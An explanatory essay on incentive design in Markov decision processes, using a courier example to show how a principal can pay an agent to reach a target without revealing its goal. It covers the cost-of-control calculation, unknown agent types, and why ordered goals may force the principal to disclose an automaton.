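# Whether incentive schemes can hide a principal's objective from the agent they pay

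## What it means for payments to hide a goal

In economics and control theory, a principal offers payments to influence what another party, the agent, does. The agent chooses its actions to maximise its own reward plus the payments. Principals do not always say what the payments are for. A developer may buy up a street through front companies, and an examiner does not reveal which chapters will be tested. This secrecy raises the questions of whether the payments still work and whether the agent can infer their purpose anyway.

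### A courier and her client

Suppose a bicycle courier gets a message from a client she has never met, offering her extra pay for taking certain streets at certain points in her round. She will get 3 euros for leaving the station by Mill Lane on the first leg and 2 euros for crossing the bridge on the third. She still carries her ordinary parcels, and the client does not say why he wants her on those streets.

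The client is the principal and the courier is the agent. The incentive scheme is his full list of offers, which sets how much he pays for each action at each place and time. The corner where she stands is the state, the street she picks is her action, and her move to the next corner is a transition. Transitions are deterministic if a given street always takes her to the same corner, and stochastic if chance affects where she ends up, as when a raised bridge leaves her on the wrong side of the river. Her reward is what a leg is worth to her without the client's payments, which is the delivery fees minus the effort of riding. A policy is a rule for which street to take at each corner on each leg.

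How far ahead the courier plans also matters. Suppose Market Street is worth 5 euros to her and Mill Lane 3, and the client's bonus raises Mill Lane to 6. If she considers only the next leg, she takes Mill Lane. But suppose the leg after Market Street earns 4 euros and the leg after Mill Lane earns 1. If she plans two legs ahead, she compares 9 euros with 7 and takes Market Street despite the bonus. Her planning horizon, N, is the number of steps she plans before she receives new offers and plans again.

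A Markov decision process (MDP) combines these pieces in one model. It has a finite set of states, including a starting state, and each state has a set of available actions. Taking action a in state s earns a reward R(s, a) and leads to each possible next state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), where these probabilities sum to one. In *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives*, Savas, Gupta and colleagues (2019) also label the states, with labels such as "bridge" or "warehouse", so that a principal can state a goal in terms of the places an agent visits. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so where the courier can go from the bridge does not depend on how she got there. If the states are only street corners, they do not record what she has already done, which is a problem for a client who wants things done in a certain order.

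Write γₜ(s, a) for the payment on offer at step t for taking action a in state s. It is zero or positive, so the principal can pay but cannot fine. Over one planning horizon the agent picks the policy that maximises the expected value of

R(S₁, A₁) + γ₁(S₁, A₁) + … + R(S_N, A_N) + γ_N(S_N, A_N),

where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t. Then the offers for the next N steps arrive and it does the same again. Savas and colleagues give the example of a person who plans her schedule week by week.

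The client's goal appears only in his own problem, not in that sum. His problem is to find the cheapest scheme under which the courier's best plans achieve the goal with the highest probability that any policy could reach. Savas and colleagues assume that the principal knows the agent's rewards and planning horizon, and that it pays an offer if and only if the agent takes the action in question. They defend the assumptions about rewards and horizon by saying that one can often know or infer such things, as with a manufacturer, which generally wants to maximise profit by the end of the fiscal year. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* (2020) uses the same kind of model, but there the principal does not know which of several types of agent it faces, and has to bring every type to the target while keeping the worst-case expected cost down.

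Readers who know principal-agent models probably know ones in which the agent's actions are hidden from the principal. In the textbook model, which *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) takes as its starting point, the principal sees only outcomes, which depend partly on luck. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places a problem of this kind in every state of an MDP: the principal sees the state and offers a contract that pays by outcome, and the agent then chooses an action the principal cannot see. In the courier example, the client knows which streets the courier took, but she does not know his goal.

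### Three questions in one word

"Hiding" a goal can mean that the principal never has to mention it, that the agent cannot guess it, or that an agent who would object to it never gets the chance. Knowing whether a payment scheme hides a goal in one of these senses is little help in working out whether it does so in the others.

In one sense, a goal is hidden if the payments work without the agent being told what it is. Savas and colleagues use this sense when they write that a principal can hide its objective. For the payments to work, the courier must be able to tell from the offers what each street will earn her. She can do this with "3 euros for Mill Lane on the first leg" but not with "3 euros for Mill Lane, provided my errand is half done by then", because she cannot work out her earnings until the principal explains the errand. Savas and colleagues do not model how the agent interprets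 the incentives.

If every bonus lies on a street leading to the same warehouse, the courier can probably guess the goal even if the client never states it. A goal is uninferable if the agent's beliefs about it stay the same after the agent has seen the payments and its own route. This standard is demanding, because any change in belief violates it. Suppose the courier starts out thinking that the client is equally likely to care about the warehouse, the bank or the embassy. If the offers raise the probability she gives the warehouse from one in three to one in two, the goal has leaked, even though she is far from sure of it.

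Some agents try to guess the principal's goal and fail. The Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026) describes people who did piecework on language data for Appen, an Australian company that held US military contracts worth $17 million between 2005 and 2020. One of them, a Somali refugee in Kenya, transcribed recordings for Appen at various points from 2015 to 2018. He and his friends used to ask each other what the work was about but never reached a conclusion. The recordings came as unconnected clips a couple of minutes long, such as someone in a market and then someone talking about security in the city. Two of Appen's military contracts mentioned Somali, but the reporters could not establish whether his clips were connected to them. This is one man's recollection, but it fairly illustrates how cutting a job into small pieces can keep even a curious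 worker from learning its purpose.

Whether the agent would refuse if it knew the goal depends on what it values, not just on what it knows. If the client is arranging a surprise party for the courier's boss, she may guess the whole plan by the second leg and keep riding. If he is scouting a burglary, she may stop. Savas and colleagues motivate their work with a hostile case, in which an agent that knew the objective would reject the payments because its behaviour would benefit an enemy. But the agent in their model simply chooses the option with the larger total of rewards and payments. The purpose of the payments doesn't affect its choice, so refusal on those grounds appears only in the motivating example. In that example, the principal needs to do more than leave its goal undisclosed, because an agent that works out the goal will refuse just as it would if told.

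It is also somewhat ambiguous what the principal is hiding. In March 2024, three people in their twenties set fire to a warehouse in east London and filmed the blaze. One of the units held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) reports that, according to the British investigation, the three did not know they were working for Russia. They did know which building to burn, so in MDP terms they knew the target state but not the identity of the principal. Formal work on hidden goals deals mainly with the target, but agents in the real world may care more about who benefits.

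### Why a principal conceals and why an agent might mind

The London fire illustrates the most obvious motive for hiding a goal, which is that the agent might refuse. Sahuquillo cites two research institutes that counted 151 known operations linked to Russia in Europe between February 2022 and February 2026. The researchers identified 172 people involved, 95% of whom had no formal ties to Russian intelligence. That figure does not show that most of them were deceived, because it does not measure what they knew.

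Adevărul's *Oamenii obișnuiți care fac treburile murdare ale Rusiei*, a Romanian account of an investigation by the news organisation Politico, describes recruits who get single errands, such as taking a photograph, posting a parcel or moving an object, and who may know almost nothing about the wider operation. Investigators say that a 63-year-old man carried massage cushions with incendiary devices inside them from Latvia to Lithuania. Prosecutors attribute a series of parcel fires to him and nine others. One of the parcels caught fire at Leipzig airport in July 2024, shortly before it was due to be loaded onto a cargo plane. All ten say that they did not knowingly work for Russian intelligence, but they are defendants, so their word needs some caution.

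In 2019 Premise, a San Francisco company whose app pays people small sums for tasks like photographing buildings, pitched its services to a US special operations task force in Afghanistan. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the presentation said tasks could be designed to "safeguard true intent". Premise replied that the document was hypothetical and did not reflect the service it gave military clients.

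In other cases the agent would still agree, but would charge more if he knew the goal. Suppose a developer needs twenty adjoining plots, each worth 100,000 euros to its owner, for a project worth 10 million. After buying nineteen at that price, he holds land worth 1.9 million. Ignoring other costs, he would now pay up to 8.1 million for the last plot so that the project could go ahead, and an owner who understands this can ask for most of that sum. Lawyers call this strategic holdout. It is less of a problem if no owner knows about the project. Kelly (2006), in *The "Public Use" Requirement in Eminent Domain Law*, argues that private buyers can generally avoid holdouts by buying through secret agents, so they don't need the state to take the land for them. A government usually can't do this because it debates its plans in public. Lehavi and Licht mention Walt Disney's secret purchases as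 the famous example of a buyer who disguised his identity.

A principal may also stay quiet because an agent who knew the measure would aim at it and neglect the purpose behind it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, define gaming as an agent exploiting an incentive scheme in its own interest, to the detriment of what the designer wanted. One of their examples is law schools that cut their full-time intake to raise median test scores in a published ranking. They trace secrecy as a remedy back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates would study the whole syllabus if they could not know which part the examiners would test. Bentham's candidates know the goal, competence across the syllabus, but not how the examiners will measure it, so this is a narrower kind of concealment than the courier's client practises.

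Among the agents, the property owner loses money by not knowing the principal's goal. The gig workers have a different kind of objection. Joan Kinyua, who heads the Data Labellers Association in Kenya, told the reporters in the Pulitzer Center story that workers sometimes learn afterwards that a project endangered other people or went against their morals or culture, and then keep blaming themselves. Better pay would not obviously resolve that complaint. For anyone in the Leipzig defendants' position, the purpose of an errand can determine whether it was a delivery or a terrorist offence.

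### Two origins

*Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (Myerson, 1983) addresses one version of the problem. It considers a principal who has private information and designs a mechanism, meaning the rules that coordinate what his subordinates do. To conceal his information, he must choose a mechanism that doesn't depend on it, even though the information may well affect which mechanism he prefers. Suppose the courier's client offers the bridge bonus only on days when he expects a certain van to cross. The bonus then reveals that he expects the van. If he offers it every day, it no longer reveals this, but he pays for many crossings that are no use to him. Myerson developed a theory of "inscrutable" selection, in which the choice of mechanism reveals nothing.

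Savas, Gupta, Ornik, Ratliff and Topcu came to the subject from control engineering and presented their paper at a conference in Nice in December 2019. Most of it is about how to compute the cheapest payments that make an agent with a finite planning horizon carry out a task. They treat hiding as a practical question, and look for conditions on the environment and the length of the horizon under which an adversarial principal can steer such an agent without disclosing its objective. They do not cite Myerson, whose principal has to worry about what his subordinates will conclude from the offer itself. That dilemma would not arise in their model, because their agent holds no beliefs about the principal that an offer could change.

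## How payments steer an agent to a target, and what they cost

An agent that holds no beliefs about the principal can only add the payment offered for an action to what that action already earns. The principal therefore has to work out how much he would need to pay for each action at each place and time, and then find the cheapest set of payments that brings the agent to the target.

The principal makes offers for N steps at a time, and the agent makes a new plan from its current state each time it receives a batch. This can repeat forever, but the agent never looks past the end of its current plan.

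Savas and colleagues' three assumptions each help the principal set prices. He knows the agent's rewards, so he can calculate what it gives up by taking a given action. He knows N, so he can tell how far ahead the agent looks when weighing that loss. And he pays only for actions the agent takes, so he can make offers across the whole map, including places the courier would reach only by bad luck, and the offers on streets she never rides cost him nothing.

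### The price of one action

The calculation runs backwards from the end of the plan. Let Vₙ(s) be the most the agent can expect to earn from state s over steps n to N if nobody pays it anything. Nothing after step N counts, so V at step N + 1 is zero everywhere. Let Qₙ(s, a) be what the agent can expect if it takes action a at step n and does its best from then on:

Qₙ(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s, a, s′) Vₙ₊₁(s′),

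where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Vₙ(s) is the largest of these values among the actions available in s. Starting at step N and working back to step 1 gives every V and every Q. The cost of control is then

φₙ(s, a) = Vₙ(s) − Qₙ(s, a) + ε,

where ε is a small positive amount. In words, the principal makes up the difference between the best the agent could do and what the chosen action would bring it, and adds a little on top.

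At the fork, Market Street is worth 5 euros to the courier and Mill Lane is worth 3. If she plans one leg at a time, V is 5 and Q for Mill Lane is 3, so the client must pay her 2 + ε euros to take Mill Lane. The 3 euros he offered earlier was almost a euro more than he needed to pay.

Suppose she now plans two legs. The second leg earns 4 euros after Market Street and 1 euro after Mill Lane, with no choice to make on either, so these are the values of V at step 2. At step 1, Q is 5 + 4 = 9 for Market Street and 3 + 1 = 4 for Mill Lane, so the price of Mill Lane rises to 5 + ε. If she instead reaches the fork on the second leg, her plan doesn't include what follows, and the price falls back to 2 + ε.

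| How the courier plans | Value of Market Street | Value of Mill Lane | Price of Mill Lane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One leg ahead | 5 | 3 | 2 + ε |
| Two legs ahead, fork on the first leg | 9 | 4 | 5 + ε |
| Two legs ahead, fork on the second leg | 5 | 3 | 2 + ε |

The same turn at the same corner can have different prices at different points in a plan, but the prices do not change from one plan to the next because the agent's own rewards stay the same.

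If ε were zero, the client would offer exactly 2 euros in the first case, and both streets would be worth 5 euros to the courier, who might then take either. Any payment above 2 euros works, so there is no smallest payment that works, but the client can get as close to 2 euros as he likes. Over a whole route, the extra cost is ε times the expected number of steps before the payments end. If the route takes ten steps and he is willing to overpay by one cent in total, he can set ε at a tenth of a cent.

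Later papers make different assumptions about what a tied agent will do. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* assumes that a tied agent does whatever is worst for the principal, so ε is needed there too. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, assume that a tied agent does what is best for the principal, so an exact cheapest scheme exists. I would be wary of relying on that second assumption with a courier who has her own reasons for preferring Market Street.

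Under this formula, the agent gains almost nothing from the arrangement. The two-leg courier would earn 9 euros without the client. With him she earns 3 for Mill Lane, 1 for the next leg and 5 in payments, which is again 9, plus ε for each leg. Ben-Porat and colleagues base one of their algorithms on the fact that an efficient bonus leaves the agent with the same total it would have had without it. The price depends on what the courier gives up, not on what the client gains. A property owner who learns about a developer's project can hold out for more, but the courier can't, because the model doesn't let her make a counter-offer.

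She breaks even only over the legs she plans together, though. If she plans one leg at a time, the client can pay her 2 euros to take Mill Lane, and her next leg is then worth 1 euro instead of 4. Ignoring ε, she earns 6 euros over the two legs instead of 9. The payment covers her loss on Mill Lane but not the 3 euros she loses on the next leg, which the client would have had to cover if she had planned both legs together.

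### From prices to a route

Knowing the price of each action isn't enough to decide which ones to pay for, because a cheap first turn may lead to a district where every later turn is expensive. Savas and colleagues solve this problem in stages.

Because prices depend on the step, the method first makes a separate copy of each state for each step number. "At the fork on the first leg" and "at the fork on the second leg" become different states, and after step N the count goes back to 1. A map with 25 corners and a horizon of 4 becomes a model with 100 states.

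They then sort the states into three groups: the target states, the states from which no policy can reach the target, and all the others. A courier stranded across the river with no way back is in the second group. Once the agent is in either of the first two groups, further payments can't affect whether it reaches the target, so the search treats those states as end points.

The next stage is to find the highest probability with which any policy reaches the target, and then the cheapest policy that achieves it. Both are linear programs, meaning problems in which one minimises or maximises a weighted sum subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns in the second are the numbers λ(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The program minimises

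Σ λ(s, a) φ(s, a),

which is the expected bill. One set of constraints keeps the traffic consistent: the agent must leave each state as often as it enters it, with one extra departure from the starting state. Another constraint requires the λ's to add up to the highest possible probability of success, when each is weighted by the chance that its action leads straight into the target. Standard software solves large programs of this kind, and the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

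This order puts success strictly ahead of cost. If one route reaches the warehouse with probability 0.99 for 100 euros and another with probability 0.98 for 1 euro, the client chooses the first. Most clients would probably prefer the second, though the first might suit someone who must have the result at any price. The model cannot represent this trade-off because it does not include how much the goal is worth to the principal.

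The principal can also go wrong when turning the linear program's solution into payments. Savas and colleagues give an example with three states in a row, the last of which is the target. From the middle state the agent can go on to the target, which costs the principal 1, or back to the start, which costs nothing. An agent that goes back once and then on to the target costs 1, the same as an agent that goes straight there, so the linear program may return a solution that uses both actions in the middle state. If the principal then picks one of the two arbitrarily and always steers the agent to it, he may pick the way back, and the agent will move between the first two states forever.

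A second linear program prevents this. It holds the probability of success and the cost at their best values and minimises the expected number of steps. Pointless loops add steps, so they drop out. Savas and colleagues prove that the principal can then choose any action with a positive λ in each state and still reach the target with the highest possible probability at the lowest cost. (In their example the loop is entirely free. A positive ε would put a small price on every lap.)

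The principal has one chosen action for each place and step. He offers its cost of control, and nothing for the alternatives. A large payment further along does not tempt the courier off the route, because each payment only raises the chosen action to the level of the best alternative at that corner, plus ε. To keep the comparisons even, the scheme also offers ε for one action in places where the principal has no further interest. Every remaining step is then worth exactly ε more than before, whichever way she turns, so the chosen action is always better than the best alternative by ε.

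The scheme takes very little effort to run. Each time new offers are due, the principal checks whether the agent has reached the target or can no longer reach it. If either is true, he sets every payment to zero. Otherwise he sends the same list again. An attentive agent may learn something about where the target was from when the payments stop.

The agent never needs to be told the target. The right street for the courier depends only on which corner she is at and which leg of her plan she is on, and she can see both. So for reachability goals, the client shares only the payments. Ordered goals such as "the bank, then the warehouse" are less simple, because the right street may also depend on where she has already been.

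### The cheapest route and the shortest

Savas and colleagues test the method on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, and the principal wants it in the top right. It can move left, right, up or down, and the outcome of each move is certain. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it is. The reward for each move is a random whole number from 0 to 9. The agent has a horizon of 1, so it takes whichever move gives it the most immediately.

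Without payments, the agent ends up moving back and forth between two cells forever, but payments make it reach the target with certainty. The shortest route takes 8 steps and would cost the principal 12 units. The cheapest takes 10 steps and costs 9 units plus 10ε, a saving of 25%. The longer route is cheaper because its moves are closer to what the agent would have chosen anyway.

The 25% comes from a single grid with random rewards, so it doesn't indicate how much a principal would save elsewhere. The example also depends on the model's assumption that the principal loses nothing by waiting. A client whose van crosses the bridge at noon might be happy to pay 12.

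With a horizon of 1, the agent also doesn't consider where a move leads. It leaves its rewarding loop one step at a time, and each payment covers only the difference in reward between two moves. The payments end once it reaches the top right corner, and from then on it gets only the rewards available in that part of the grid.

### When the principal misjudges the horizon

The prices are right only if the principal has the right N. If the client thinks the courier plans one leg ahead when she actually plans two, he offers a little over 2 euros for Mill Lane, and she turns it down because she wants more than 5. If he thinks she plans two legs ahead when she plans only one, she accepts his offer, but he pays 3 euros more than he needed to.

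Overestimating the horizon is not always safe. If the leg after Mill Lane earns 8 euros instead, a courier who plans two legs compares 11 euros with 9 and will take Mill Lane for almost no payment. One who plans a single leg still compares 3 with 5 and wants more than 2 euros. A client who wrongly assumes she plans two legs will offer almost nothing, and she won't take Mill Lane. Savas and colleagues leave it to future work to infer the horizon from behaviour or to design payments that work without knowing it.

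### When the principal does not know the agent's rewards

Researchers had studied payments in MDPs for more than a decade before the 2019 paper, and had considered unknown rewards from early on. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) study what they call policy teaching, in which a principal with a limited budget, such as a teacher with a fixed supply of gold stars, wants the most valuable behaviour the budget can buy. A linear program finds the payments if the principal already knows which policy he wants. Having to choose the policy as well makes the problem NP-hard, even when he knows the agent's rewards exactly, so computer scientists do not expect any fast method to solve every case.

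Their proof turns the knapsack problem into an incentive problem. Each item has a weight and a value. Taking an item costs the agent its weight and earns the principal its value, so the principal has to pay the weight to get the item taken. Choosing what to buy on a fixed budget is then the same as choosing what to pack in a bag of limited capacity. The principal in Savas and colleagues' problem has no budget limit, so he never has to give up one purchase to afford another. This is largely why his problem is so much easier. Ben-Porat and colleagues later found fast approximations for two kinds of budgeted problem. In the first, outcomes are random but each state has only one predecessor. In the second, outcomes are deterministic and the number of steps is fixed. One of their motivating examples is a navigation app that rewards drivers for passing businesses that have paid for advertising.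 A driver could accept such a reward without learning which business had paid.

When the agent's rewards are unknown, Zhang and Parkes have the principal make offers and observe how the agent responds. They don't want him to question the agent, partly because they consider it intrusive and doubt he could make the agent answer. Suppose the client sees the courier take Market Street and concludes only that she likes it at least as much as Mill Lane. He guesses that she values it 1 euro more and offers her 1.50 to take Mill Lane. She stays on Market Street, so the difference must be at least 1.50. He offers 2.50 and she switches, so the difference is at most 2.50. In the full method, each observed policy rules out a set of possible reward functions, and the principal keeps guessing among the rest until none of them would allow a sufficiently better result. Zhang and Parkes prove that this ends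 after a bounded number of rounds. In their experiments, with up to 20 states and 5 actions, it took very few. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) applies the same approach to a principal who wants one particular policy.

The method relies on the agent not thinking about future offers, which Zhang and Parkes assume. A courier who noticed that each refusal brought a better offer would turn down 2.50 as well and wait for 5. The client may have a secret goal, but the method works by discovering the lowest price the courier would accept, which she also keeps secret.

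*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* studies a principal who has a finite list of the agent's possible types and the rewards of each. One simple scheme that always works is to compute the cost of control for every type, for each action the principal wants, and offer slightly more than the highest. If getting a courier to take Mill Lane costs 2 euros for one type and 4 for another, the principal offers 4 + ε and both take it. This is quick to compute, but he overpays every courier of the first type.

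Finding the best possible offers is much harder. The principal could use early offers to learn the agent's type and then adjust later ones, so the best offer at any moment may depend on everything that has happened so far. Savas, Gupta and Topcu prove that this general problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers believe some of those problems are harder than any in NP. If the principal must make the same offers whenever the agent is in the same state, the problem becomes NP-complete, and it stays NP-complete even when every action has only one possible outcome.

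If one type of agent demands at least as much payment as every other type for every action in every state, the principal can plan as if he faced that type and use a linear program to find the lowest worst-case cost. This condition might hold for couriers who differ only in how much they dislike detours. It fails if one courier hates hills and another hates traffic, because neither demands more on every street.

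Two examples in the same paper show what the principal can do when there is no such type. In one, a retailer wants to sell four products to a customer who may be any of three types. The types differ in which products they think belong together. The retailer first discounts only product 1, the one product that no type regards as a priority. It then discounts the other three at once. One type buys product 2 and another buys product 3, so the retailer can learn about the customer's type from the purchase and tailor the remaining discounts. The computation took 0.4 seconds.

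In the other example, a ride-sharing company wants a driver in a particular part of Austin, Texas, at rush hour. The map has 54 regions. One type of driver cares about distance, one about congestion and one about both. All three would stay where they are without payment, so the company learns nothing by watching. The exact method ran out of memory after six hours. An approximate one took about 26 minutes and found a scheme that costs at most 1.52 times the optimum.

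Reddi and Brunskill argued in *Incentive Decision Processes* (2012) that a principal who wants to reduce his costs may not have to identify the agent's rewards fully. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, by Ma, Han and colleagues (2025), the principal doesn't try to identify them at all. Instead, he adjusts the payments a little at a time, using the agent's responses to estimate which direction of change will help him. He arrives at a scheme that no small change would improve, although a very different scheme might be better. *Learning to Lead* (2025) covers a harder case, in which the agent's type changes at random from round to round and the principal knows neither the type nor the probability of each type. He also has to learn his own reward function as he goes.

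In *Active Inference via Incentive Design* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the principal uses payments solely to find out the agent's type. He wants different types to behave as differently as possible, so that he can tell them apart through unreliable sensors. The paper tests this on a 10 by 10 grid with five equally likely types, which differ in their rewards and in how often they slip sideways when they move. The principal identified the right type 28.73% of the time on average without payments, and 57.12% of the time with payments in 20 of the cells. Blind guessing would give 20%.

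Wei and colleagues suggest that payments could be used, for example, to tell ordinary employees from malicious intruders. An intruder who recognised the payments as a test would have good reason to act like an employee, but the agents in their model respond only to the rewards and don't consider what their choices reveal.

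## Ordered goals in a random environment: why the agent may have to be told

So far the client has wanted the courier at one place, and any route would do. Now suppose he wants her to visit the bank and then the warehouse. When she is at the station, where he wants her to go next depends on whether she has already been to the bank. He can keep track of this by watching her. But he sends his offers for the next N legs together, before the random outcomes of those legs are known. So if an offer depends on her past, he has to tell her which part of her past counts.

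### Writing down an order

Savas and colleagues state goals like this in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing sequences of events. If B labels the bank and C the warehouse, the client's goal is

♦(B ∧ ♦C).

The symbol ♦ means "eventually" and ∧ means "and". The formula is true of a route if the courier visits the bank and later the warehouse. The language also has symbols for "not" and "until". Savas and colleagues use only formulas that a finite stretch of route is enough to satisfy. "The bank, then the warehouse" qualifies because she has done it once she reaches the warehouse after visiting the bank, but "never cross the bridge" does not, because she might still cross it later no matter how long she has avoided it.

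A courier who goes to the warehouse, then the bank, then the warehouse again still satisfies the formula. Going to the warehouse before the bank does no harm unless she can't get out again, an exception that matters below.

To check whether a route satisfies the formula, one doesn't need to remember the whole route. A finite automaton does the job. It is a short list of memory states, with a rule for moving between them each time the courier arrives somewhere:

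| Memory state | What it records | On reaching the bank | On reaching the warehouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| q₀ | She has not been to the bank | Move to q₁ | Stay in q₀ |
| q₁ | She has been to the bank but not yet to the warehouse afterwards | Stay in q₁ | Move to q₂ |
| q₂ | She has done both in order | Stay in q₂ | Stay in q₂ |

Some goals require even less memory. *On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* includes a construction that records only whether the agent has visited a target. It has two copies of every state, and the agent moves to the second set of copies after the visit.

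Savas and colleagues then build a product model, in which each state combines a place, a step number and a memory state. The probabilities of moving between places stay the same, and the memory state changes according to the label of the place where the agent arrives. With four places, three steps and the three memory states above, the product model has 36 states. The ordered goal becomes a reachability goal, because the client wants the courier to reach any product state that contains q₂. The client can compute the cheapest payments with the same linear programs as before.

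The courier's own rewards do not depend on whether she has been to the bank, so the cost of control for a given street on a given leg is the same in every memory state. But the street the client wants to pay for changes with the memory state, so his list might contain two different lines for the station on the third leg, one for q₀ and one for q₁. A courier who doesn't know what q₀ and q₁ stand for can't tell which line will apply to her. Savas and colleagues therefore say that the principal has to share the automaton, which they treat as the same thing as sharing the objective.

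Adding memory to the states is a much older idea than the 2019 paper. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove considered rewards for behaviour that extends over time. Adding enough history to the states always makes such rewards fit an MDP, but designing those states by hand is often difficult. Their algorithm takes rewards attached to temporal-logic formulas and builds an equivalent MDP automatically.

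In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues apply an automaton of this sort to software agents that learn by trial and error. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and take it to an office. Entering the office earns it a reward of 1 if it has picked up the coffee and nothing if it hasn't, so the same move from the same place can earn different amounts. The reward therefore depends on history when only the robot's position is known, and adding the automaton's memory state removes that dependence. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping enough memory to turn the reward back into an ordinary Markovian one.

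Toro Icarte and colleagues want the agent to see the automaton. They argue that someone has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure, and that a robot that knows its job has two stages can learn it in fewer attempts. In their experiments, agents that used this structure learned faster and often found better policies. A client who hides the automaton gives up that advantage. But the courier in Savas and colleagues' model already knows the map and the odds, so she needs the automaton only to work out what the client will pay her.

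### The bank, the warehouse and the third leg

Savas and colleagues give an example in which a list of payments that takes the past into account does better than any list that ignores it. The example has four states, which fit onto the courier's map. The courier starts at the station (s₀ in their notation) and can choose between two streets.

- River Road (action a₁) is unpredictable. With probability 0.4 it takes her to the bank (s₂). With probability 0.4 she ends up stranded across the river (s₁), and with probability 0.2 she is turned back and finds herself at the station again.
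- Warehouse Lane (action a₂) always takes her to the warehouse (s₃).

From the bank she can only return to the station. She values each trip on River Road at 1 euro and values nothing else. She plans three legs at a time. Without payments she would take River Road whenever she was at the station and would never go to the warehouse.

The example depends on the far side of the river and the warehouse both being dead ends. If she could get back from across the river, she could keep trying until she reached the bank, and the client could get what he wants with certainty. If she could leave the warehouse, going there too early wouldn't matter.

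The best plan for the client is River Road until she has been to the bank, and then Warehouse Lane as soon as she is back at the station. Let x be its probability of success from the start. She gets to the bank on the first attempt with probability 0.4, after which success is certain, and with probability 0.2 she is back where she began. So

x = 0.4 + 0.2x,

which gives x = 0.5. No policy does better, and any policy that achieves 0.5 must send her down Warehouse Lane the first time she returns from the bank.

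The first two legs are easy. It takes one leg to reach the bank and another to return, so if she is at the station on either of those legs she can't have been to the bank yet. The client wants River Road both times. By the start of the third leg, the possibilities are these:

| Where she is | Has she been to the bank? | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the station | Yes, she went on the first leg and came back on the second | 0.40 |
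| At the station | No, River Road turned her back twice | 0.04 |
| At the bank | Yes, she has just arrived | 0.08 |
| Across the river | No | 0.48 |

The first two rows have the same place and leg, so a payment that depends only on place, action and time must be the same in both. But the client wants Warehouse Lane in the first and River Road in the second.

Suppose the client pays for Warehouse Lane. The courier who has been to the bank goes to the warehouse and completes the errand, which contributes 0.40. The one who hasn't also goes to the warehouse but gets stuck there, which contributes nothing. The one who is at the bank returns to the station on the third leg. Any courier at the station on the fourth leg has just come from the bank, so the client can safely pay for Warehouse Lane again in his next batch of offers, which adds 0.08 and brings the total to 0.48.

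Suppose instead he pays for River Road. A courier who has already been to the bank now takes an unnecessary risk. She is stranded with probability 0.4, and otherwise she can still finish later, so her chance of success is 0.6. One who hasn't been to the bank has the usual chance of 0.5, if the client steers her perfectly from then on. The total is at most

0.40 × 0.6 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.34.

If the payment could depend on her past, he would pay for the right street in each case and get 0.40 + 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.50.

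| What the client pays for at the station on the third leg | Probability of success |
| --- | --- |
| Warehouse Lane in every case | 0.48 |
| River Road in every case | 0.34 at most |
| Warehouse Lane if she has been to the bank, River Road if she hasn't | 0.50 |

The correct ceiling for the first option is 0.48, but Savas and colleagues give 0.46. They don't show how they got this figure, but it equals 0.50 minus 0.04, the probability that she is at the station without having been to the bank. That subtracts too much, because half of those couriers would have failed even under the best plan, so sending them all to the warehouse lowers the chance of success by only 0.02. Making the client repeat the same three-leg list in every batch doesn't explain 0.46 either, since that would lower his chance to about 0.44. Both 0.46 and 0.48 are below 0.50, so the mistake doesn't affect the conclusion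 that no payments of this kind achieve the maximum.

Larger payments would not help. If an agent's total earnings depend only on its location, its actions and the time, it has no reason to act differently because of where it has been. If the client made the two streets exactly equal in value, the courier might happen to choose according to whether she had been to the bank, but she would have no incentive to. If she chose at random, the client's chance of success would lie between those of the two streets.

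Reward functions can have the same problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers three ways of specifying a task and proves that, for each, some environments have tasks that cannot be expressed by any Markov reward function, which is one that doesn't depend on history. The paper also gives efficient procedures that either find a suitable reward function or establish that none exists. Savas and colleagues give conditions under which payments that don't depend on the past are sure to be enough, but no test that settles every case.

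### Does the principal have to share its objective?

In the introduction to their published paper, Savas and colleagues conclude from the example that, in general, a principal cannot induce the behaviour it wants unless it states its objective explicitly. In the paper's conclusion, they write more cautiously that the principal "may need to share" it. The proof supports only the narrower claim that payments which depend on state, action and time alone can fall short of the maximum. To conclude that the principal must share its objective, one must also assume that every richer kind of payment gives the objective away.

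The client would have to add payments that depend on whether the courier has been to the bank. River Road is worth 1 euro to her on the third leg, so he needs to offer a little over 1 euro for Warehouse Lane. His list could say, "On the third leg, from the station, 1.01 euros for Warehouse Lane if you have been to the bank on this round, and 1 cent for River Road if you haven't." She can work out exactly what she will earn, and she will do what he wants in both cases.

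The agent learns from this rule that a visit to the bank matters and that the client wants her at the warehouse afterward. On such a small map, that is almost the whole formula. But she doesn't learn the client's purpose, because the rule would be the same whether he was testing how long a cash delivery takes or planning to rob one. If she would refuse only on learning who benefits, nothing in the rule would make her refuse.

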